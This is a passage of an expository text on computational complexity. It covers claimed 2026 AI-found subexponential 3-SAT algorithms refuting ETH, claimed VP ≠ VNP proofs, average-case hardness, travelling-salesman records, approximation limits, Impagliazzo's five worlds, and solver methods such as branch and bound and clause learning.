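The next step turns counting into a sum over a network, which Majdoddin (2026) calls the clique sum in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. The network has K nodes, with a line between every pair. Each line carries a string of bits, and each node has a table with a number for every combination of strings on its lines. The task is to multiply the matching entries from all the tables for each possible choice of strings, then add up the products. We can picture each node as holding a batch of clauses and each line as carrying the variables that two batches share. If each table has a 1 where the variables satisfy its batch and a 0 elsewhere, each satisfying assignment adds 1 to the total.

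With three nodes, computing the clique sum means multiplying three matrices and adding up the diagonal of the result. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that matrix multiplication can be faster than the schoolbook method, by using additions and subtractions to save multiplications. Anthropic's algorithm uses cancellation on a larger scale. The two ends of each line must agree on its string, and a product of equality tests enforces this. The algorithm replaces the tests on a set of lines with an exactly equal sum of positive and negative terms. It can evaluate each term with little computation by choosing an order that suits that term. Within each term, it merges groups of nodes to get a smaller clique sum, then applies the same procedure to that sum.

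Each level of this procedure squares K, the number of nodes the algorithm can handle, and multiplies the exponent, measured per bit on the lines, by about 1/√2. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent falls in proportion to 1/√(log K), which is why the running time contains a square root. The gain comes slowly because halving the exponent takes two levels, which raise K to its fourth power.

OpenAI's algorithm reaches a subexponential bound by other means. Shiva Kintali has written a simplified version of the proof. John Cook reports that it combines sparsification with a limit on how often each variable occurs, a step called spectral replacement, and rational interpolation, which recovers a ratio of two polynomials from its values at several points.

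### The size at which the new algorithms win

According to Anthropic's manuscript, its bound in terms of the number of clauses, m, beats trying every assignment only when log m exceeds 8,000. That means more than about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ clauses, whereas the observable universe has around 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Majdoddin calculated how large a formula must be before each algorithm's proven running time beats the best older methods.

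| Algorithm | Formulas | Crossover size: 2 to the power of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, as published | As many clauses as variables | 33,858 (clauses) |
| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's improvements | As many clauses as variables | 420 (clauses) |
| OpenAI's, from an appendix | As many clauses as variables | 44 billion (clauses) |
| Anthropic's, as published | Any 3-SAT formula | 2.2 trillion (variables) |
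| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's improvements | Any 3-SAT formula | 8.6 billion (variables) |
| OpenAI's, from the main text | Any 3-SAT formula | At least 10.9 billion (variables) |

For an arbitrary 3-SAT formula, even the improved version of Anthropic's algorithm has an advantage only when the number of variables is so large that writing that number down would take about a gigabyte. Majdoddin wrote the preprint with help from Anthropic's Claude models, and several of its figures are estimates that leave out smaller terms. In a separate note, Tulsyan arrived at the same figure of 2³³⁸⁵⁸ for the published algorithm.

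Better constants won't close this gap. Majdoddin proves that, in his cost model, no algorithm that merges nodes on a grid as Anthropic's does can speed up general 3-SAT on formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. OpenAI's algorithm works differently, but he estimates that it would still need formulas of size about 2³⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰, even with improvements that he considers justified but has not proved. For any formula a person or computer could write down, the older methods still have the best guaranteed running times.

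### The state of the review

Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version of OpenAI's proof establishes a slightly weaker running time than the manuscript, but still one fast enough to refute ETH. A Lean check makes an error in the reasoning very unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the formal definitions of 3-SAT and running time match the intended concepts, and that the formal theorem contradicts ETH.

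OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says it has asked outside experts to shepherd the new results. For ETH, they are Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT, a prominent sceptic of the hypothesis. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* adds that OpenAI asked the group to write its own explanations of the result and will not seek academic credit for it. Geekweek reports that some academics objected to a company choosing who examines its work.

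In *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), an interview with the news agency AFP published by The Standard, the three also said they were helping to organise an independent review of both companies' claims. Williams said he felt vindicated. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof. The review had no publicly reported outcome by early December 2026.

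Researchers describe ETH's status differently. Brunner and colleagues state that ETH is false, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) says only that the two preprints claim to refute it. Two companies published proofs that use different techniques, and both report that theirs passed a machine check, so it is reasonable to treat ETH as very probably false while the review continues.

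### The claimed proofs that VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026 the same two companies published proofs of a lower bound. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. VP contains the families of polynomials whose degree grows at most polynomially and that can be evaluated with polynomially many additions and multiplications. VNP is a wider class. The permanent is the standard example of a member of VNP that seems to lie outside VP.

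The permanent of a matrix closely resembles its determinant. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Both have n! terms for an n × n matrix, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ when n is 20. The minus signs let us simplify the matrix row by row without changing the determinant, so we can compute it in about n³ steps. This shortcut does not work for the permanent.

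Anthropic's paper claims that the number of operations needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial, even if the result only has to be approximate in a certain algebraic sense. kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* says the paper has about 70 pages and some 73,000 lines of Lean, and lists an internal research version of Claude as its only author. OpenAI's proof appeared about six hours later and takes a different approach, according to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. Anthropic acknowledged that no human mathematician had yet checked its work. Three independently written proof checkers have accepted the Lean proof, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), but there is no public record of a full expert review.

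If the proofs are correct, VP ≠ VNP is an unconditional lower bound, but only for computations built from additions and multiplications. An ordinary computer can also read and act on the individual bits of a number, so the result does not imply P ≠ NP. Varun Kanade of Oxford believes the results could bring researchers closer to settling P versus NP, though this would probably require new approaches, РБК-Україна reports. Aaronson was more optimistic, writing in a blog post quoted by Root.cz that, in response to the whole series of discoveries, he felt for the first time that such a proof might not be far away.

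### What falls with ETH and what stands

A theorem of the form "if ETH holds, no algorithm for this problem runs in subexponential time" is still valid if ETH is false, but it then gives no information about the problem. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 published papers relied on ETH.

For some problems, the old conclusion also becomes false. If a translation into 3-SAT barely increases the number of variables, the new algorithms also solve the original problem in subexponential time. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* gives the guest-list problem as an example. It also identifies problems that may not benefit, such as those whose solution must form one connected piece of a graph. The natural way to express connectedness in a formula uses about n log n variables. Substituting n log n for n in the new running time gives an exponent larger than n, so this translation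 does not help.

Most conditional bounds still hold in a slightly weaker form if we replace ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. Under SH, no algorithm solves SAT on formulas of length L in O(2^(L^(1 − ε))) steps for any ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict SH, because n log log n / √log n exceeds n^c for every fixed c < 1 once n is large enough. Brunner and colleagues prove that SH is equivalent to the same statement about 3-SAT, with the number of variables n in place of L.

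SH also implies limits for other problems. A known reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with s variables and clauses into a travelling salesman problem with about s² towns on a flat map. An algorithm that solved this problem for N towns in 2^(N^0.4) steps would therefore solve 3-SAT in about 2^(s^0.8) steps, which SH rules out. More generally, SH implies that the exponent cannot be N^(0.5 − ε) for any fixed ε > 0, which is slightly weaker than the ETH bound that the exponent cannot grow more slowly than √N.

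SH is too coarse to preserve every distinction that ETH supported. One example is the problem of choosing one point from each row of a k × k grid so that all the chosen points are connected to each other. Trying all combinations takes k^k steps. ETH implied that no method could reduce this to 2^(O(k)), but SH does not imply this. Stefan Szeider has proposed adopting the bound from ETH as a separate hypothesis.

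NP-completeness rests on proven reductions, not on ETH. P versus NP remains open because 2^(n log log n / √log n) still grows far faster than any polynomial. Deployed encryption is safe from the new algorithms, which are faster only on formulas far larger than any a cipher produces. Impagliazzo told AFP, in an interview republished by The Standard, that the current result is not a security threat, although future extensions might require stronger encryption.

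A fast algorithm can help prove that other problems are hard. Williams showed in 2010 that large enough improvements on exhaustive search would imply new circuit lower bounds. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026) uses the October algorithms for this purpose.

### Limits on AI that rest on a conjecture

An argument that a hard problem will limit AI systems should rest on the weakest assumption that supports its conclusion. For example, the claim that faster hardware does little for a system stuck on an exponential problem does not depend on ETH. Even with a method that takes 2^(n^0.9) steps, fast enough to violate ETH, a machine that performs a billion steps a second could handle at most 70 items in a day, and one a thousand times faster could handle only 88.

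ETH does not establish a limit at any particular size, because it is only the claim that some positive ε exists. If ε were one ten-millionth, ETH would be consistent with an algorithm that takes 2^(n/1,000,000) steps, which is two steps for a million variables. Neither ETH nor its refutation determines how long a formula of that size takes to solve.

The evidence for these conjectures is also weaker when the argument is about AI. It is largely that people have failed to find better algorithms, and a system that searches for algorithms better than people can might succeed. Researchers had worked on 3-SAT for decades without finding a subexponential algorithm before two AI models each found one, apparently on the same day. P ≠ NP has much broader support than ETH had, but an argument that no AI could ever find a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT still assumes P ≠ NP.

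In November 2026 Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir published a refutation of a long-standing hypothesis about finding groups of mutually connected points in a graph. Brunner and colleagues have already set out weaker assumptions to use if SH fails. The next assumption after SH is that SAT takes at least 2^(L^c) steps for some c > 0. If that also failed, theorists could still conjecture that SAT takes more than 2^((log L)^c) steps for every c. SAT would then still take far more than polynomial time, but algorithms much faster than any known today could exist.

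## Checking whether the instances at hand are hard

A hardness theorem, conditional or not, shows only that every fast method fails on some inputs, and those inputs may never come up in practice. Before applying one to a real task, we should ask whether typical instances are hard, whether ours have structure that some method can exploit, whether a nearly optimal answer would do, and whether we are free to change the problem.

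### Typical instances

In 1992 David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque measured how hard random 3-SAT formulas are. They built each clause by picking three variables at random and negating each with probability one half, then counted the steps a standard search program took. Formulas with few clauses per variable were easy, because they have many satisfying assignments. Formulas with many clauses were easy too, because the program soon ran into contradictions. The number of steps peaked at about 4.3 clauses per variable, where roughly half the formulas had a solution. Physicists later calculated that large formulas switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable near 4.27.

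A random assignment satisfies a three-variable clause with probability 7/8, so a random formula with n variables and m such clauses has 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ satisfying assignments on average. Above 5.19 clauses per variable, this average shrinks towards zero as n grows, so nearly every formula is unsatisfiable. The change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable formulas happens below 5.19, because a few formulas with a huge number of solutions raise the average. With 100 variables and 427 clauses, the average is about 220,000, although nearly half of the formulas have no solution.

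The difficulty of these formulas also depends on the method and on whether the task is to find a solution or to prove that none exists. In 2002 Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina introduced a method that finds solutions to formulas with a million variables at 4.2 clauses per variable, but it cannot prove that a formula has no solution. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi had shown in 1988 that programs like the one in the 1992 experiments need exponentially many steps to prove that random formulas have no solution at any fixed ratio of clauses to variables above the threshold. For the "easy" formulas with many clauses, the number of steps still grows exponentially, but more slowly than near the threshold.

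Formulas from real tasks are rarely random. Planning problems written as formulas can have millions of variables and clauses, and *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that SAT programs still solve them. By contrast, OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 tries every assignment on any formula that fits in a computer's memory, according to Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

Average running time is an unreliable test of whether a problem is "easy on average". A program that takes n steps on most inputs but 2ⁿ steps on one input in 2ⁿ has an expected running time of only about n + 1 steps. If a second program takes the square of the first one's time on each input, the rare inputs alone add 2ⁿ steps to its average. Leonid Levin's 1986 definition avoids this problem by requiring slow inputs to become rarer as they become slower. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo,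 1995) explains the definition as a contest between someone who poses problems and someone who solves them. If a problem is easy on average, a poser who draws instances at random can gain at most a polynomial advantage, because finding a hard instance also takes a long time.

### Structure that makes large instances easy

Sometimes one small feature of an instance controls how hard it is. A fixed-parameter algorithm takes f(k) × n^c steps, where k measures that feature and c does not depend on k. In the guest-list problem, for example, suppose the host wants to leave out at most k people so that no two remaining guests are on bad terms. An algorithm can pick any pair on bad terms, try leaving out each of the two in turn, and repeat. Each step leaves out one more person, so there are at most 2ᵏ cases. With 1,000 people and k = 20, that is about a million cases, compared with about 3 × 10⁴¹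 ways to choose 20 people to leave out. If k is instead the number of people to invite, theorists believe that no fixed-parameter algorithm exists.

Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman described a similar feature of SAT formulas in 2003. They called a set of variables a backdoor if a fast method can solve the rest of the formula once those variables have the right values. In a logistics-planning formula with 6,783 variables, they found a backdoor of only 12 variables, which have 4,096 possible settings. The solver still has to find the backdoor, and there are about 2 × 10³⁷ sets of 12 variables, so it relies on good guesses about which variables matter.

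A compiler can create the structure it needs by rewriting a program in single-assignment form, as many compilers do. In this form, each variable receives its value at only one place in the text, so a variable that the original program sets in two places becomes two variables. Around 2005, several research groups noticed that the conflict graphs of such programs are always chordal, which means that any ring of four or more points has a line joining two points that are not neighbours in the ring.

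A compiler can colour a chordal graph with the fewest possible colours in polynomial time. It can use the same method as for programs without branches, giving each new variable any free register, provided it reaches each variable's definition before its uses. All the earlier variables that conflict with the new one are in use at that moment, so if the program never has more than k values in use at once, at least one of k registers is free. Chaitin's hard graphs do not arise, because his variable x, which many blocks set, becomes many separate variables. Choosing which values to move to main memory is still NP-hard.

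### Finding a good tour and proving it best

Proving that an answer is optimal can take much more work than finding a good one, as the tour of 24,978 places in Sweden shows. According to the log in the University of Waterloo's *SW24978*, in August 2001, after about five and a half days of computing, researchers had a tour only 0.01% longer than the shortest. Proving that a later tour, found by Helsgaun, was the shortest took about 85 years of computer time.

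The proof had to rule out any shorter tour without listing every possible tour. The researchers let each link between two towns take any value from 0 (unused) to 1 (used), including fractions. They required the values of the links at each town to add up to 2, and those of the links leaving any group of towns to add up to at least 2. Every real tour obeys these rules, so the shortest fractional solution cannot be longer than the shortest tour. Linear programming, a standard technique, finds this solution efficiently.

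Adding more rules that all tours obey raised the lower bound to 855,391, which proved that Helsgaun's tour was at most 0.0241% too long. To close the gap, the researchers split the problem into cases, such as tours that use a certain link and tours that don't, and computed a new bound for each. The last of five such runs examined 167,263 cases. Raising the bound by the final two units took about eight years of computer time, and the University of Waterloo team says it would not have attempted this without already knowing Helsgaun's tour.

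The table lists other large instances. Most of the figures come from the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* and *3D Star TSPs*.

| Places to visit | Number | At most this much too long | Computer time to prove it shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish towns | 24,978 | 0 | 85 years |
| UK pubs | 49,687 | 0 | 250 years |
| South Korean bars | 81,998 | 0 | 44 years |
| Stars | 109,399 | 0 | 128 days |
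| Populated places worldwide | 1,904,711 | 0.0471% | No proof yet |
| Stars | 2,079,471 | 0.00074% | No proof yet |
| Stars | 1,331,906,450 | 0.38% | No proof yet |

Yuichi Nagata found the shortest known world tour on 17 October 2025. According to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*, it is about 7.5 million kilometres long, 44 metres shorter than the previous record. The largest instance with a proven shortest tour has 119,614 stars, but the university's *hyg119614* explains that it splits into two separate problems, the larger of which is the 109,399-star instance in the table.

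The number of places is a poor guide to how hard the proof is. The Korean tour has far more stops than the British one, but its proof needed 2,121 cases, compared with 557,271 for the British tour. Part of the difference comes from better methods, since the researchers spent much more time on each case in the later computation. They also wonder whether they were lucky with the Korean instance.

### What approximation can guarantee

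The gaps in the table apply only to the instances listed there. A guarantee has to cover every instance, and the known guarantees are much weaker. If a direct trip is never longer than a detour, a method that Nicos Christofides published in 1976 always gives a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest. According to *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025), the best guarantee since then is 1.5 − 10⁻³⁴ times the shortest length. The paper also uses the AI system AlphaEvolve to prove that guaranteeing any factor below 111/110 is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time method returns tours at least about 0.9% too long on some instances. The world tour's gap is about a twentieth of that, so it is evidently not one of the hardest cases.

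The best possible guarantee is a tour somewhere between 0.9% and 50% longer than the shortest. *TSP integrality gap via 2-edge-connected multisubgraph problem under coincident IP optima* (2025) explains the conjecture that the linear-programming bound from the two basic rules is always at least three-quarters of the shortest tour's length. Sanjeev Arora showed in the 1990s that, for towns on a flat map, polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee a tour within any fixed percentage of the shortest, however small. If distances can be arbitrary, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tour even within a thousand times the shortest length, unless P = NP.

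For some problems, theorists know exactly how good an approximation a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee. In MAX-3SAT, the goal is to find an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. If each clause has three different variables, setting every variable by a coin flip satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction of the maximum.

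Håstad's proof concerns equations that fix whether the sum of three variables, each 0 or 1, is odd or even. He showed that it is NP-hard to tell systems where some assignment satisfies nearly all the equations from systems where no assignment satisfies much more than half. We can write each equation as four clauses, one for each combination of values that violates it. An assignment breaks exactly one of these clauses if it violates the equation, and none if it satisfies it. If half the equations fail, then 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 of the clauses fail. An algorithm guaranteed to satisfy more than 7/8 as many clauses as the best assignment does could therefore tell the two kinds of system apart.

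Håstad's theorem is a worst-case result, so a solver may still satisfy every clause of the formulas it is actually given. But the theorem shows that accepting less than the best answer doesn't always make a problem easy, though people often assume it does.

When a program stops before it has an optimal answer, a lower bound shows how much better the optimal answer could be. Eurasia Review recommends that routing software report such a bound with its route, so a dispatcher can decide whether to let it keep running.

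### Changing the problem

People can often change a problem in ways its formal statement doesn't allow. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way, but *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that the owner can put barcode tags on the floor so that the robot always knows where it is. This turns a planning problem with partial observation into a much easier one where the state is visible. A delivery company can move a depot or ask customers to accept a wider delivery window.

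This option is open only to someone who controls the conditions. A company can redesign its own warehouse, but it cannot choose how a protein folds or which cipher a rival uses.

### Instances that people make hard

A cryptographer needs instances that are almost always hard and whose solutions they already know. Multiplying two large prime numbers takes a computer a fraction of a second, but in 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues used about 2,700 core-years to recover the two prime factors of a 250-digit number. Approximation usually doesn't help an attacker, because decrypting a message with a nearly correct key produces noise if the cipher is good.

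A cipher based on an NP-complete problem can still be insecure. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman based one on a packing problem of this kind. The instances it generated had a hidden structure, which Adi Shamir used to break the basic version in 1982. *Average-Case Complexity*, a survey, notes that all of cryptography depends on problems in NP that are hard on average.

Opponents can also look for inputs that make a usually fast method slow. The sorting method Quicksort typically needs tens of millions of comparisons to sort a million items, but about 500 billion on the worst input. An attacker who knows how a server runs Quicksort can overload it by sending such inputs. Making some of Quicksort's choices at random can protect the server, because the attacker can then no longer work out which inputs will be slow.

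Chaotic systems such as the weather are hard to predict for a different reason, which is that small errors in measuring their starting state grow quickly. If errors double every two days, a thousandfold improvement in measurements extends a forecast by only about 20 days. A faster computer cannot make up for the missing information. This limit has little to do with complexity theory, although the slow return on effort resembles that of an exponential problem.

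### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Nobody knows whether hard instances are common in NP or how easily people can produce them. Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, each with a different answer and all consistent with what theorists could prove in 1995.

| World | What is true there | What a general solver could do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something equally useful | Solve any problem whose answers it can check quickly |
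| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average | Solve almost every instance, since even finding a hard one takes a long time |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | Fail in many fields, but learn to imitate unknown programs from examples |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography is impossible | Fail on problems whose posers know the answer |
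| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography works | Fail to learn a secret even after hearing two strangers agree on it in public |

In Algorithmica, programmers would only have to specify what counts as a correct result. A machine could find proofs as quickly as Gödel had imagined and find the simplest program that reproduces an expert's decisions, but no code would be secure.

Heuristica sounds almost as good, but Impagliazzo warns that solving times could compound there, because the time to solve a problem may depend on how long it took to come up with it. Suppose solving each problem takes twice as long as all the work that led to it, and each solution raises the next problem. The total work triples with each problem, and after ten problems it is 59,049 times the initial effort. A similar difficulty affects the design of the smallest circuit for a task. A method for checking circuits might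 work on nearly all of them but fail on the smallest ones, which are the only ones the designer wants.

*Hardness Amplification of Optimization Problems* (2019) notes that worst-case theory might not reflect reality well if we live in Heuristica. Ruling out Heuristica would require proving that if NP problems are hard in the worst case, they are also hard on average. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (2026) explains that one natural kind of reduction cannot do this for NP-complete problems unless complexity classes collapse in ways theorists think unlikely. Shuichi Hirahara has a partial result for the polynomial hierarchy, which extends NP to questions such as "Is there a small circuit that is right on every input?" If all problems in the hierarchy are easy on average, they also have worst-case algorithms that take 2^(O(n/log n)) steps.

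Impagliazzo considers Pessiland the worst of his five worlds, because it has hard problems that nobody can use for cryptography. Its inhabitants could still learn and compress data unusually well, because Pessiland has no one-way functions, which are closely tied to data that is hard to compress. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes several more possible worlds between Heuristica and Pessiland, which differ in what a machine can learn efficiently.

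Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was closest to the real world, but he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". In 1995 every public-key system believed secure was a variant of three designs, and efficient ways to solve factoring and a related problem would break all three. Cryptographers have since developed systems based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Miklós Ajtai proved in 1996 that a method for solving random instances of one lattice problem could be used to solve the worst instances of another, so in this case average-case hardness does follow from a worst-case assumption. That assumption is unproven, and the lattice problems involved are not known to be NP-hard.

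### Whether hardness limits a general solver

*10 quick takes about AGI* claims that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI or human abilities. It argues that hardness results mainly concern deterministic methods that must solve every instance, and that a solver can instead exploit regularities, use heuristics, approximate, or avoid the problem altogether. The records for large tours support much of this, since the NP-hardness of the travelling salesman problem did not imply that solving a tour of 81,998 bars was infeasible.

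The claim goes too far, because researchers have also proved limits on some of these alternatives. Håstad's theorem restricts what approximation can guarantee. Randomness probably doesn't help much either, since most theorists believe that any problem a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time is in P. If one-way functions exist, anyone can generate instances that any efficient program, even one designed by a superintelligent system, will almost always fail to solve. Nearly all the instances generated this way are hard, so a solver cannot succeed by avoiding a few rare inputs.

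*Complexity no Bar to AI* says that some ciphers would probably withstand a superintelligence, but that this is unlikely to matter if the system can get what it wants another way. It lists ways in which intelligence agencies obtain encrypted information without breaking the cipher, such as stealing keys and tampering with hardware. This is a reasonable objection to treating cryptography as a general barrier, but another way is not always available. If the owner of a message has destroyed the key and every unencrypted copy, nobody can read it without breaking the cipher.

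## Search, decomposition and checking as shared parts of solvers

Every problem in NP translates into SAT, so one good SAT solver can serve thousands of problems in scheduling, circuit design, planning and other fields. When a person or an AI system improves that solver, all of these uses benefit. Whatever the problem, most solvers propose candidate solutions, prune those that cannot succeed, split what remains into smaller problems, and check the results.

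### The General Problem Solver

In 1957, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon tried to build one program that could solve problems in many subjects. Their General Problem Solver (GPS) kept its problem-solving method separate from its knowledge of any particular subject. They described it in *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer* (1959).

GPS used means-ends analysis. It compared the current state with the goal, picked an important difference between them, and looked up an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If the operation did not yet apply, GPS made the operation's preconditions a new goal and applied the same method to that goal.

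The web page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* traces a run in which GPS turns the formula "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". GPS first swapped the two sides of the "and". The left side then had an "if-then" where the goal had an "or". GPS considered a rule that converts between "and" and "or", but rejected it because applying it required changing the "if-then" first, which was no easier than its current goal. It then used another rule to replace "if not P then Q" with "P or Q". Swapping P and Q completed the proof, after 16 goals in all.

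By 1969 George Ernst and Newell had applied GPS to eleven kinds of task, mostly puzzles and textbook exercises. For each task, people had to supply the operations, the types of difference, and a table showing which operations reduce which differences. The table seldom narrowed the choice to a single operation. With three possible operations at each step, there are about 3.5 billion sequences of 20 steps and about 10¹⁹ sequences of 40.

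Removing one difference can also bring back another. Suppose a robot has to stack block A on B and B on C, and C starts on top of A. If the robot works on getting A onto B first, it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then it has to take A off again to move B. If it puts B on C first, A ends up under both other blocks. A planner that handles one difference at a time will undo its own work in either order.

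### Why checking matters to the design

For many problems, checking a candidate solution takes far less work than finding a correct one. A 3-SAT formula with 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible assignments, but testing one takes at most 12,000 look-ups. A solver with a reliable check can therefore use unreliable sources of candidates, such as rules of thumb or random guesses, because a bad candidate wastes time but cannot produce a wrong answer.

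If each proposal is correct with probability p, and proposing and checking it takes time t, the expected time to find a solution is t/p. At a microsecond per attempt, a source of proposals that is right once in a million attempts needs about a second. One that is right once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts is too slow to be useful, so the rest of the solver has to raise p by ruling out bad candidates early.

A claim that no solution exists is harder to check than a solution. SAT solvers can write out a proof for a separate program to verify, but the proof may be enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to show that every colouring of the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 in red and blue includes three numbers a, b and c of the same colour with a² + b² = c². The proof filled about 200 terabytes, too much for a person to read, but a program checked it.

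### Branch and bound, and dynamic programming

Branch and bound looks for the best solution to a problem, such as the most valuable load for a van that can carry 10 tonnes, by splitting the problem into cases. For each case, it solves an easier version whose best value is at least as good as the original's. If that value doesn't beat the best solution found so far, nothing in the case can, so the method discards it.

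| Crate | Weight in tonnes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 50 |
| B | 4 | 36 |
| C | 6 | 45 |
| D | 3 | 15 |

Loading the crates with the highest value per tonne first gives A and B, worth 86. To check whether a load with C could be better, we pretend we can cut crates up. C leaves four tonnes free, and filling them with four-fifths of A brings the total to 45 + 40 = 85. No real load with C can be worth more, so we discard all eight selections that include it. If we leave out C and take D, the best we can add is A and half of B, for a total of 15 + 50 + 18 = 83. These two calculations rule out 12 of the 16 selections, and A and B together are the best of the remaining four.

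The proof that the Swedish tour is the shortest used bounds computed in the same way, with fractional links instead of fractional crates. The total running time is the number of cases multiplied by the time to compute each bound. If the bounds are loose, the method discards almost no cases and may examine nearly all 2ⁿ selections of n crates.

Dynamic programming suits problems in which the same smaller problems keep recurring. It solves each of them once, stores the answer, and builds larger answers from the stored ones. For the van, let V(i, w) be the most valuable load that uses only the first i crates and weighs at most w tonnes. The program either leaves crate i out or takes it and fills the remaining capacity as well as possible:

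V(i, w) = max( V(i − 1, w), valueᵢ + V(i − 1, w − weightᵢ) )

The program considers taking the crate only if it fits. With 100 crates and a capacity of 1,000 tonnes, the table has about 100,000 entries, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ possible loads. Running time is the number of distinct subproblems multiplied by the work for each. Memory usually runs out before time does. With weights in grams, even the four crates in the example need about 40 million entries. Bellman's method for the travelling salesman problem would have to store about 10 trillion lengths for 40 towns.

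### Local search and Monte Carlo tree search

Local search starts with a complete candidate solution and keeps making small changes that improve it. In a round trip, a small change might remove two links and reconnect the pieces the other way. A tour of 1,000 towns has 498,500 such changes, so a computer can test them all quickly. Helsgaun found his Swedish tour with a more elaborate version of this method.

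Local search often stops at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though better ones exist elsewhere. To escape, a program can restart from another random candidate or sometimes accept a change for the worse. Simulated annealing accepts a change that makes the solution worse by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), and gradually lowers T. A change with Δ = 10 has a 37% chance of being accepted when T is 10 and a 0.005% chance when T is 1. Local search cannot prove that no solution exists, and it does not help open a combination lock, because the lock gives no sign that a combination is nearly correct.

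Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom named in 2006, is designed for sequences of decisions such as moves in a game. It builds a tree of possible moves by repeating four steps:

1. Follow the most promising moves from the current position until there is a move it has not tried.
2. Add that move to the tree.
3. Play the rest of the game at random.
4. Record the result at every position along the way.

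A common formula scores how promising a move is by adding its win rate to √(2 ln N / n), where N is the number of visits to the position and n is the number of times the search has tried the move. After 100 visits, a move with 48 wins in 80 tries scores 0.60 + 0.34 = 0.94, while a move with 10 wins in 20 tries scores 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18. The search therefore tries the second move next, despite its lower win rate, because there is less evidence about that move. Many programs now use a trained neural network to guide these choices and to evaluate positions, instead of evaluating them by playing random games.

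Monte Carlo tree search takes time proportional to the number of games it simulates multiplied by their length, and it can stop at any time and return the best move found so far. It typically fails by choosing a move that lets the opponent win with a precise reply, which is called a trap. If the opponent has 30 replies and only one of them wins, random play misses that reply 29 times out of 30, so the move looks safe. Raghuram Ramanujan, Ashish Sabharwal and Bart Selman found in 2010 that traps only a few moves deep are common in chess.

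### Conflict-driven clause learning

Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). Nordström (2015) explains in *On the Interplay Between Proof Complexity and SAT Solving* how CDCL grew out of DPLL, a backtracking method from the early 1960s. DPLL gives one variable a value, works out the consequences, and tries the opposite value if a clause fails. It finds most of the consequences by unit propagation, which makes a clause's last alternative true when all the others are false. CDCL also works out why a clause failed and adds the reason to the formula as a new clause.

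Take a formula with three clauses:

- not a or b
- not a or c
- not b or not c

If the solver sets a to true, "not a or b" forces b to be true and "not a or c" forces c to be true, which makes "not b or not c" false. To find the reason, the solver combines the failed clause with the clauses that forced its variables. Since c is either true or false, "not b or not c" and "not a or c" together imply "not a or not b". Combining this with "not a or b" in the same way leaves "not a". The solver adds "not a" to the formula and never sets a to true again. With a false, any values of b and c satisfy the formula unless both are true.

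This way of combining clauses is called resolution. From "C or x" and "D or not x", it derives "C or D", where C and D stand for the rest of each clause. *On Enumerating Short Projected Models* (2021) explains that in a larger formula, the solver keeps applying resolution until only one alternative in the new clause depends on the latest decision. It then jumps back, often past several decisions, to a point where the new clause forces a value.

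Clause learning helps most when a conflict does not depend on most of the earlier decisions. If a solver sets 20 unrelated variables before the variable a, plain backtracking could reach the same conflict under each of the roughly one million combinations of their values, whereas a clause learner needs to reach it only once. *An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers* (2026) proves that the difference in running time can be exponential.

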